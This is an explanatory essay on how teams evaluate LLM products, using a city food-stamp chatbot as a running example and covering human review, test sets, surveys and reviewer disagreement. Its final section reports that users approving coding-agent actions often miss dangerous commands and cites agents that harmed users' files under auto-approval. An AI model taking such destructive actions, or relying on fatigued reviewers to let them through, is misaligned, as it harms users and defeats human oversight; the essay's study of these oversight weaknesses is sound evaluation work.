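# Why evaluation of LLM systems lags behind their deployment: human review, ad hoc prompt testing and missing safety benchmarks

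## What does it mean to test a product built on a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these models and sell access to them. Other organisations use the models in chatbots, writing aids, search tools and programs that write code. An LLM product is any software that uses an LLM for some of its functions, and the term includes both the model and everything around it. The supplier is the company that sells the model, and the product team is the people who build the product. The product team can seldom inspect or retrain the model. Evaluation means any systematic check of whether the product does what it should, and practitioners often call one such check an "eval".

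Suppose an American city puts a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about public benefits. Most of the questions are about food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), which the federal government funds and the states run. A small product team in the city's technology office built the chatbot on a supplier's model. The chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, so a fault that affects one in a hundred affects 100 a day.

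### The parts of an LLM product

Suppose a resident asks the city's chatbot, "I lost my job and I have $10,000 in the bank. Can I get food stamps?" Propel, a company that makes software for people on food stamps, tests new models with a similar question. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* explains that federal policy sets an asset limit of $2,750 for most households, but that only 13 states still generally applied such limits in early 2025. If the city is in one of the other states, a good reply tells the resident that the savings will probably not matter and explains how to apply. Any part of the chatbot can introduce an error into that reply.

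| Part | What it does | How it can spoil the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text | Quotes the federal limit and tells the resident not to bother applying |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions, written by the product team, in every conversation | A line demanding very short replies squeezes out the point about state rules |
| Retrieved documents | Supply passages that a search step finds in the city's files and adds to the prompt | The search turns up an out-of-date policy manual |
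| Tools | Let the model call other programs, such as an eligibility calculator or an appointment calendar | The calculator still uses last year's income limits |
| Interface | Gives the resident a place to type and read | The text box cuts off long messages, so details about the household never reach the model |

In every case, the resident sees a wrong answer from a chatbot. A better model would fix the misquoted limit, but quite possibly none of the other faults.

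A fault in one part of the product can also cause faults in another. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such products into three layers: the ordinary code on the outside, the step that assembles the prompt, and the model at the core. It describes how a formatting error in the outer code can produce a faulty prompt, which leads to a strange reply. A tester who checks each layer separately can miss such a fault.

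Similarly, in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. (An agent is an LLM product that takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task.) Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. A bug in another update kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning during a session. A new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies and, together with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code. The interface other companies use to access the same models was unaffected. Although Anthropic makes both the model and the product, it needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug.

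The product built around a model can also greatly improve its answers. The evaluation company Vals AI ran the same twelve models in four set-ups on its *Public Benefits Bench*, a test built from 459 food-stamp scenarios, and graded the replies against criteria that policy experts had checked. On average, the models met 28.2% of the criteria when they had to answer immediately and unaided, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% when they could ask follow-up questions, and 58.4% with both. Newer models do better (the leader scored about 77% with both aids in October 2026), but the comparison still matters to a product team because the team partly decides whether its chatbot asks follow-up questions.

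### How this differs from testing ordinary software

A conventional software test compares an output with a specified result. For a given income and household size, the city's eligibility calculator should return a specific figure, which a tester can write down beforehand. The calculator returns the same figure on every run unless something has broken.

Ma and colleagues point out that most of the code in an LLM product is conventional, and that the usual tests of single functions, connections between components and performance under heavy load apply to it directly. The text that the model produces is harder to test.

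A language model can give different outputs for the same input. It builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Developers can remove that randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, but replies can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

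The replies vary because the servers process many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The researchers rewrote the relevant code and got 1,000 identical replies, so the variation is avoidable, though the model ran more slowly. But a product team that rents its model has no control over the supplier's servers, and perfect repeatability would not help much with residents who each word the question differently. In a medical experiment, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that two people had described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in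 very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

A second difficulty is that many different replies may be acceptable. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that what counts as a good reply can depend on context, on phrasing and on who is asking. A test therefore has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real failures, and it may pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the product. For the savings question, Propel considered having a program look for a word such as "eliminated" in the reply, as a sign that the model had mentioned that states had dropped asset limits. Such a program is easy to write, but it would reject a good explanation that used other words, and it could accept a bad one that used the right word in the wrong place.

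Often, too, nobody has written down what counts as a bug. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 practitioners at Microsoft who were adding language models to the company's products. One said the hardest part of the work was the question "What is a bug?", which had set off many arguments. The savings question could start such an argument, and a programmer could not settle it by reading the code. A reply that gives the $2,750 limit matches federal policy, but Propel marks it down if it leaves out that most applicants face no limit. Propel also notes that a state agency, which has to consider all its clients, might want a different answer than a legal aid lawyer representing one of them would.

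### Four decisions behind a score

Because the standard is so often unwritten, a team has to make it explicit before a test result can mean much. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, separate four decisions that people tend to run together. For the benefits chatbot they might come out as follows:

- The construct is the quality that matters: the reply leads the resident to the right next step.
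- The measurement is the way the team observes that quality: two experienced caseworkers read a sample of conversations and mark each one against a written guide.
- The metric is the number the team reports: the percentage of sampled conversations that both caseworkers mark as correct.
- The criterion is the pass mark: at least 95%.

A team can go wrong at any of these points and do well at the others. If it measures helpfulness by counting thumbs-up clicks, it may be measuring how polite the chatbot was. Setting the pass mark means judging how much harm is acceptable, although it looks like the most technical of the four. At 10,000 conversations a day, a 95% pass mark would leave around 500 faulty ones, and someone has to decide whether the city can accept that. A pass mark on the average also treats all errors alike, though wrongly telling an eligible family not to apply is surely worse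 than giving the wrong closing time for an office.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should define the concept they want to measure as a separate step, before they design the measurement. Abstract qualities such as fairness or reasoning skill can mean several things, and whoever designs the measurement picks one meaning, knowingly or not. Few people outside the technical team can dispute a definition that exists only inside a scoring program, so writing it in plain words lets caseworkers and residents argue about it too.

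### Testing the model and testing the product

Model-level evaluation tests the model alone on standard tasks. It usually relies on a benchmark, a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, meant to make systems comparable. Product-level evaluation tests the model together with its prompt, documents, tools, interface and users. For an agent, this includes checking what the system actually did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked. The evaluation should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

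Results at the two levels can differ widely. Bean and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to three models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They then recruited 1,298 members of the British public and gave some of them the same models to consult. These participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well be better at drawing information out of people. But part of the problem was how participants used the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out relevant information, and people did not always take up a correct suggestion.

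Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment closer to the city's chatbot. They put difficult food-stamp questions to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Some saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many of the suggestions were right. Caseworkers without suggestions scored 49%. Those whose suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate scored about 76%, well below what they would have scored by copying the chatbot. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. Measuring only the chatbot's accuracy would not have shown how much correct suggestions helped caseworkers or how much wrong ones harmed their answers.

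Vals AI's test falls between the two levels. It includes conversation and search, but a second language model plays the resident. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients and found that they got better results than real people did, and that the two sets of results were only weakly related. That is a reason to treat scores from simulated conversations as provisional until somebody has watched real residents use the chatbot.

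### Before release and after

Testing before release lets a team find faults before they do harm. It also lets the team check whether a later change has broken something that used to work, which is called a regression. But the team has to guess what people will ask. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* warns that real users' inputs will probably vary much more than the ones a team makes up, and advises logging every interaction after launch so that new kinds of questions can be added to the tests. Monitoring after release shows what people really do, but it catches faults only after they have reached users.

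The main methods available to the city's team are these:

- Vibe check: someone tries the chatbot and judges it by impression.
- Human review: people read and grade its outputs.
- Test set: the team keeps its own collection of inputs, with expected outputs or grading rules, and reruns it after changes.
- LLM judge: a language model grades another model's outputs according to instructions, and may itself make mistakes.
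- Red teaming: testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses.
- A/B test: the team gives two versions to different groups of real users and compares the results.
- Monitoring: the team tracks errors, complaints and samples of conversations while the product is in use.

These overlap in practice, since a test set still needs a way to grade answers. A later part of Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes a test set that uses yes-or-no answers, multiple choice, keyword searches, an LLM judge and human review, depending on the question. Two of its cases ask about a jobless applicant with $10,000 in the bank and differ only in the state. The expected answer is no for Texas and yes for California. In Propel's first trials, in 2025, several models got one or the other wrong or refused to answer. Guarino later put the asset-limit question to about 45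 models, and *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* reports that the newer ones handled it much better. Scores go out of date quickly, but a test set is easy to rerun when the supplier releases a new model.

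## How do teams test these products, and how large is the gap?

Nobody keeps a register of LLM products, and companies rarely publish how they test them, so most of the evidence comes from asking the people who build them.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study, and it covers agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers, led from the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and ran an online survey. They began with teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries and countries and at firms of other sizes. The 20 agents included one that handles insurance claims and one that diagnoses outages. Fourteen were in full use and six were in a final pilot.

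The researchers gathered 306 valid survey responses through conferences, an online course and social media, then narrowed them down to 86 about agents in production or in a pilot. People who had worked on several agents had to choose one, and the instructions suggested the one they knew best or the one closest to full use.

### People do much of the checking

According to the paper's abstract, 74% of production agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents didn't have to name the method they depended on most, so their answers don't support "primarily". The figure comes from an optional second part of the survey, where only 31 people answered the question about testing. They ticked every method "currently integrated into your system" that gave them confidence in the quality of its output. Twenty-three (74%) ticked some form of human checking, 16 (52%) a method that uses a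 model, and 13 (42%) a rule-based check, such as a grammar check or an industry-specific rule.

Pan and colleagues label the 52% as LLM judging, but the questionnaire lists six methods under that heading, only one of which is an LLM judge. Another is to have the model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer.

Thirty-one answers also leave a wide margin of error. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to about 15 percentage points either way for 23 out of 31. A variant that works better for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives these ranges:

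| Method | Respondents (of 31) | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checking | 23 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| Model-based checking | 16 | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Rule-based checking | 13 | 42% | 26% to 59% |

Even the lead of human checking over model-based checking could be due to chance. Twelve respondents ticked both methods, eleven ticked only human checking, and four ticked only model-based checking. If the two methods were equally common, a split at least as uneven as eleven to four would occur by chance about one time in eight. This calculation assumes a random sample, which the survey did not have, so the real uncertainty is larger.

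A bigger problem is that the 74% mixes two activities. Suppose a caseworker in the city with the benefits chatbot grades 50 of the week's conversations every Friday. This human review gives the team an estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong. In a neighbouring city, a caseworker reads each draft reply and decides whether to send it. This human approval may protect the resident who asked, but the team learns little about the chatbot's error rate unless somebody counts the rejected drafts. Both teams could truthfully tick "expert review". Pan and colleagues found both activities in their interviews. During development, experts helped to write test cases and judged responses, while in daily use engineers decided whether to carry out an agent's proposed repairs. The survey results don't show how many of the 23 did each.

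Interviews with a different group of practitioners also turned up a lot of human judgement. van der Maden and colleagues spoke to 19 people between February and May 2025. Six worked in organisations with 50 people or fewer, and the group included designers and marketing staff as well as engineers. Most built products on models that they rented. The researchers sorted the ways they tested into four kinds:

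| Kind of test | Participants who described it (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs-up buttons, or watching people use the product |
| Expert evaluation | 15 | Lawyers checking whether answers are legally accurate |
| Automated tests | 13 | A program that scores summaries against reference texts |
| Vibe checks | 12 | Trying prompts and going by "gut feeling" |

These counts cover only what participants brought up in a fairly open conversation, so the seven who did not describe vibe checks may still do them. The categories also overlap. One participant, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, scored each result out of ten and kept the scores in a huge spreadsheet. The participant still described the judgement as based on vibes, though another researcher might well have called it human review.

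An older study at Microsoft points to the same conclusion, but its numbers need to be read with care. Nahar and colleagues followed their 26 interviews with a survey that asked respondents how much they agreed with statements about the difficulties of building LLM products. They could not tell who worked on such products, so they emailed anyone who had contributed to a code repository containing LLM code, 12,878 employees in total. They received 332 replies, 182 of them to the part of the survey about LLMs.

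In the study by Nahar and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents confirmed that manual testing is common but laborious and inefficient. In their summary of earlier research, van der Maden and colleagues restate this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. But everyone on a team could agree that manual testing is laborious while the team spends a tenth of its time on it. Nahar and colleagues did not measure how anyone divided their working hours, so their study does not support the restated claim.

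A 2026 survey by HFS Research, a firm of business analysts, and QualiZeal, which sells software testing services, covered 101 quality and technology leaders at US companies. A similar share, 73%, said that developers or testers in their organisation manually review AI systems "on a sample basis", according to HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE*.

Three surveys thus put human checking at between 73% and 77%, which looks like strong agreement. But the respondents were answering different questions:

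| Source | Figure | What respondents reported | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 77% | Manual testing is common and laborious | At most 182 Microsoft employees |
| Pan and colleagues | 74% | Their agent has some form of human checking, possibly including approval | 31 people who build agents |
| HFS Research | 73% | Staff manually review a sample | 101 quality and technology leaders |

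The three figures indicate that checking outputs by hand is very common in large technology companies, among developers of agents and in ordinary large businesses, though their closeness is probably a coincidence.

### Fewer teams have tests they can rerun

Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The researchers define a benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, which can be a team's own or shared by many teams. One of the 20 teams used no automated methods and adjusted the agent by hand for each client.

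Of the five teams that had a set of tasks, one wrote it from scratch with answers from experts. The other four assembled theirs from existing material, such as support tickets and logs. Some of the remaining 15 teams may have been building one. Elsewhere in the paper, Pan and colleagues list seven teams that relied on expert review while they built test sets.

The 15 teams may still have tested systematically. A well-run A/B test can be more rigorous than a poor test set, and it uses real behaviour instead of invented questions. But it takes place after release. If the city tested a new prompt this way, some residents would get the worse version until the team had enough data to know which was better.

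The Microsoft survey provides another estimate, which also changed when another paper cited it. Nahar and colleagues report that 36.3% of respondents confirmed the statement that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise this as "only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms", which reverses the meaning. The figure also does not imply that the other 63.7% had proper mechanisms. Respondents were giving their view of a problem affecting "many teams", and those who did not confirm it may have been unsure or may have known only their own team.

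The answers about particular techniques are more useful:

- 51% of respondents had tried using an LLM to evaluate subjective qualities such as fluency.
- 49% had tried setting standards within their team for how to evaluate.
- 43% had tried automated checks that accept a range of good answers.
- 37% had tried A/B tests to compare versions.
- 30% had tried running automated evaluations on a schedule.

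These shares include the few people who tried a technique and did not find it useful. Someone who tried a technique once counts the same as someone who uses it daily, so regular use may well have been lower. Microsoft also had shared testing tools and data scientists that many smaller firms lack. But the survey dates from 2024, and testing tools have become much easier to get since then.

Reported use of LLM judges depends heavily on whom researchers ask. About half of the Microsoft respondents had tried them, and about half of Pan and colleagues' respondents used some model-based method. Only three of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed were using an LLM judge on their products, and others had considered the method and rejected it. Pan and colleagues collected their survey responses only a few months after those interviews, so the difference more likely comes from the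 samples and the wording of the questions than from a rapid change in practice.

The count of 13 participants with automated tests also calls for caution, because several of them used public leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores, to shortlist models. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but it does not test the product. None of the 19 reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on a product in use, and one described such suites as "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Eleven had tried to make their informal checks reusable, and most of those said they had not yet got as far as they wanted.

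The gap looks widest in the publicity for the HFS and QualiZeal survey. *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) appeared in India's Deccan Chronicle in November, using data from June. Both percentages are shares of all 101 respondents, including the 43% whose organisations had no generative AI in production. From these figures alone, the share of the 57% that had purpose-built tests could be anywhere from none to about a quarter.

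The other answers are less stark. Besides the 15% with a "distinct, purpose-built approach", 36% had made minor changes to their existing methods. Another 34% thought AI needed a different approach but had not implemented one, and 16% used their old methods unchanged. When asked about specific methods, 61% said they had adapted their existing automated tests, and 24% said they had a dedicated platform for validating AI. Nearly half (49%) relied on user feedback and incident reports to find problems after release, and 26% did some red teaming, which HFS describes as ad hoc. Only 3% did not check at all how their AI behaved in production.

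HFS Research treats the 61% as a sign of trouble, because conventional software tests cannot show whether an AI system behaves well. That is true of the chatbot's replies, but such tests still suit the conventional code around the model. A company that adapts its old tests for the eligibility calculator and the search step, and has caseworkers grade the replies, may be testing its product quite well, even if it has nothing it would call purpose-built.

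QualiZeal also sells outsourced testing, and its report advises companies whose testing budgets have not kept up to "Close the gap or outsource it". This commercial interest does not make the percentages false, but it may have affected which questions the survey included, and it clearly affected how the report presents the results.

### Products that passed their tests and then failed

None of these figures measures whether the tests catch the faults that matter. The technology news outlet VentureBeat asked business readers about this more directly in an August survey with 140 respondents (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% reported at least one case in the previous 12 months in which an agent or LLM feature passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

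The August figure of 61% leaves out organisations that do not test before release. A summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July survey, puts the share that had seen such a failure at just under half of all organisations surveyed. VentureBeat had reported half in June. Because the August figure has a different base from July's, it does not show that failures became more common. If four in five of the August respondents worked in organisations that test before release, for example, 61% of them would be 49% of the whole sample, about the same as in July. The margin of error on the 61% is at least eight percentage points in either direction, and more if many of the 140 respondents worked in organisations that do not test before release.

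The question also counts organisations rather than releases, so a company that launched 50 features and had one failure counts the same as a company whose only launch failed. Organisations that monitor their products closely will notice more failures, so good practice can raise the figure. VentureBeat gives no comparable failure rate for organisations that skip testing, or for conventional software, which can also fail after passing its tests. The 61% is good evidence that passing tests does not guarantee that a product will work, but it does not show that testing is ineffective.

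The monthly results also vary too much to take any one of them literally. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations that deploy autonomous agents said they already let some agents change live systems on the strength of automated tests alone, or were working towards it. In August, the figure was 56%. Between the same two months, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. It is more likely that different people answered than that over a quarter of large companies adopted one supplier's testing tools in a month.

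Plumb considers this possibility. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% in July to 53% in August, but support for automatic releases also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Plumb takes this as a sign of a real shift. However, it only rules out the larger share of final decision-makers as the full explanation. The surveys drew on separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and these groups may have differed in other ways, such as their industry or experience with agents. Plumb acknowledges that the results do not necessarily describe companies in general.

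VentureBeat also has a commercial interest, though a less direct one than QualiZeal's. Its *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* discloses that the company produces both the research and the VB Transform conference. It also notes that the June samples were self-selected and came from organisations with at least 100 employees, and that some findings indicate only a rough direction.

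### Why nobody knows the true size of the gap

These sources are all weak, but they don't all have the same weaknesses, so the points on which they agree deserve some confidence. Nearly all respondents report doing some kind of checking, and much of it relies on human judgement. Test sets and other methods built for LLM products are less common. Five of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews had a test set, 30% of the Microsoft respondents had tried scheduled evaluations, and 24% of HFS's respondents had a dedicated platform. About half of VentureBeat's respondents could recall a failure after a successful test.

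The size of the gap depends heavily on the standard used. In HFS's survey, 3% of respondents have no check on their AI in production, and 85% lack a purpose-built approach. A reasonable standard for the benefits chatbot lies between these two. The team would rerun a set of realistic questions after each change and regularly grade real conversations. No survey cited here measured whether teams do both.

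Estimating the true prevalence would also require a random sample of LLM products, which researchers can't draw without a list of products. They have instead studied whoever they could reach, which could bias the results in either direction. Developers who attend a Berkeley conference on agents may test more carefully than most, and Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached at least a pilot, which leaves out those that teams abandoned. People who answer a survey about unreliable AI may do so because they have had trouble with it.

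The studies also count different things. Pan and colleagues' survey counts agents, van der Maden and colleagues count people, and HFS Research counts organisations. A bank could have 40 LLM products, test three of them thoroughly and truthfully report that it has a test platform. All of these sources rely on self-reports. Researchers can avoid that by counting the tests in open-source code, but the code for most commercial products is private.

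More responses would not fix these problems. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October on a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries, 56% of whom could not measure the quality of their agents' output. The sample is far larger than any of the others, but Splunk sells monitoring software, and the survey was mostly about agents that help staff diagnose outages, not products that a team tests before releasing them to customers. Digital IT News' *Applause Report* describes a survey of more than 1,000 developers and testers in which 55% of organisations had released AI features. This is close to HFS's 57%, but Applause is also a testing company, and the figure covers whether organisations released AI features, not how they tested them.

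The more independent studies, by Pan and colleagues and by van der Maden and colleagues, are older. Their data are from 2025, and models and testing tools have changed a great deal since. Pan and colleagues offer their results as evidence of how practitioners work "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". They are now trying to audit deployed systems directly, which would let them compare what teams report with the tests that exist.

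## Why do teams rely on people reading outputs, and what do reviewers miss?

Checking outputs by hand is slow and expensive, yet most of the teams surveyed still do it, partly because many tasks have no automatic check. For example, it is hard to write a program that checks whether a reply about savings would leave a worried resident knowing what to do next. One of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked on software that turns clinical conversations into reports, where a single wrong word can reverse the meaning of the whole report. A program that scores reports by their overlap with a reference text would deduct very little for that error.

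Reviewers also notice faults that nobody thought to test for. *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide developed from a course on evaluation, gives the example of a support chatbot that passes refund requests to staff, as company policy requires. The chatbot would pass a test of whether it follows the policy. Someone who reads a few of the conversations may realise that the process infuriates customers, and the team only then knows to test for this.

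### Criteria drift

Reading outputs can also change the reader's idea of a good answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine practitioners who used LLMs in their work. The practitioners tried a tool that suggests grading criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks automatic checks that match those marks. The outputs came from a model that had to extract names, such as those of companies, from tweets.

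The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two people began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

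Suppose a caseworker starts by failing any chatbot reply that doesn't list the documents a resident needs. After 40 replies without a list, the caseworker decides that a link to the list is enough. The original rule may have been too strict, or the caseworker may have got used to a real flaw. Either way, the first 40 replies were graded by a different rule from the rest, and the pass rate will rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The team can correct for this by regrading the early replies if someone noticed the rule change.

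Shankar and colleagues doubt that reviewers' criteria would settle with more time, because a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output to react to. Their study can't establish this, because it was small and the participants were grading outputs from a task the researchers had given them. A caseworker who had handled food stamp cases for ten years would probably start with firmer standards.

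A later study measured how much one person's ratings change over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both sessions, which the participants did not know in advance. The reliability of their overall ratings for it was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance, so the main problem was that individuals' ratings shifted in both directions.

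Participants continued to give about the same weight to qualities such as originality and clarity. People can keep the same priorities and still grade the same thing differently, which is a separate problem from the one Shankar and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system to the first round of ratings and had it choose new ideas for the second. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. Early research ideas are unusually hard to judge, so grades for answers about food stamps may well be more consistent.

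Tool builders have started to account for criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that helps users derive scoring rules by comparing outputs that deserve different scores, so they don't have to write all the rules beforehand. The hamel.dev guide recommends reading at least 30 records and taking free-form notes before writing a detailed rubric, because reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook whatever isn't on it. It then recommends continuing to about 100 records, or further if new kinds of failure are still turning up. Shankar co-teaches the course behind the guide, so the guide applies the same thinking and is not independent evidence for it.

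### What 200 good conversations prove

Suppose the caseworker reads 200 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing wrong. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance of drawing 200 good conversations is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of conversations, which also gives 3/200, or 1.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of 1.5% means 150 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, but the sample is too small to rule out 150 failures. To lower the bound to ten a day, the caseworker would have to read 3,000 conversations without finding a failure, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each.

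This calculation also depends on the caseworker recognising every failure. A caseworker who notices only half of them could find nothing wrong in 200 conversations even if the chatbot was failing 3% of the time, or 300 times a day. The team can estimate how many failures its reviewers miss by adding some replies it knows are wrong to each batch.

Random samples also contain few examples of anything rare. If 1% of the conversations are in Vietnamese, that is 100 a day, but a sample of 200 will include only about two of them, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none. Even if the caseworker reads two and both are fine, the same formula gives an upper bound of 78% for the failure rate in Vietnamese. The team would do better to draw a separate sample for each language, but then it needs reviewers who can read those languages. hamel.dev warns against relying on machine translation, since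 it can lose the tone of a reply, and what counts as polite varies between cultures.

Reading only the conversations that users complain about also misses errors, because a resident whom the chatbot wrongly tells not to apply may believe it and never complain. What reviewers notice also depends on who they are. One team in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues had seen nothing wrong with its chatbot's tone until a young Black woman who tried it said that it seemed "really patronizing".

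### When reviewers disagree

Suppose two caseworkers grade the same 100 replies. Each passes 90 of them, and they give the same grade to 90. That sounds like strong agreement, but the full results look like this:

| | Second caseworker passes | Second caseworker fails |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker passes | 85 | 5 |
| First caseworker fails | 5 | 5 |

At least one caseworker failed 15 of the replies, and they agreed about only five of those. Two people who each passed 90% of replies at random would agree fairly often anyway. They would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

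κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If each caseworker had passed half of the replies and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. The table is therefore useful alongside kappa, particularly for a chatbot that seldom fails.

Even expert reviewers can disagree about the same outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric and instructions to grade 360 language model replies to messages about mental health. Their agreement on the rubric's eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.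 In interviews, they described different approaches to their work, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such grades produces a compromise between incompatible views, and that adding more reviewers would not fix this.

Clinicians in another study agreed much more closely on a similar subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations, with three of them reading each one. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. They had trained and practised together, used a form with 30 specific items, and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. They also all worked for the same company, Spring Health, and sorted replies into categories instead of scoring them from one to five. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell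 which difference mattered most. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, as two caseworkers would be if they had learned the rules from the same out-of-date manual.

A simpler solution, which hamel.dev recommends for most small and medium-sized companies, is to give a single expert the final say. This saves time and ends arguments, but it also hides disagreement. If any one of the three psychiatrists had worked alone, the team would have had grades that looked consistent and no sign that two colleagues would have objected to many of them.

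Experts may also never write down the standard they apply. Only six of the 19 people interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described documenting their evaluation methods for others to use. One interviewee called a meeting to clarify what everyone was evaluating and found that the designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about different things. Several said specialists were expensive to recruit, and one said the staff who tested the product found the work boring.

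Reviewers also take shortcuts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who relied on surface cues, such as an answer's length and number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Such a reviewer might approve a long reply about food stamps that includes several official-looking links but gives the wrong income limit.

### How often people approve wrong outputs

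A caseworker who approves each draft before it goes out has a different job from one who grades a weekly sample. The approver has to catch errors in individual replies, often with another draft waiting, when most drafts are fine. Several recent experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

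Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than with their own files. Real users approve 97% of requests, but most of those commands are presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

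*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found a problem with user review in 105. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to approve actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often review fails, but they show that some approval requests are impossible to judge.

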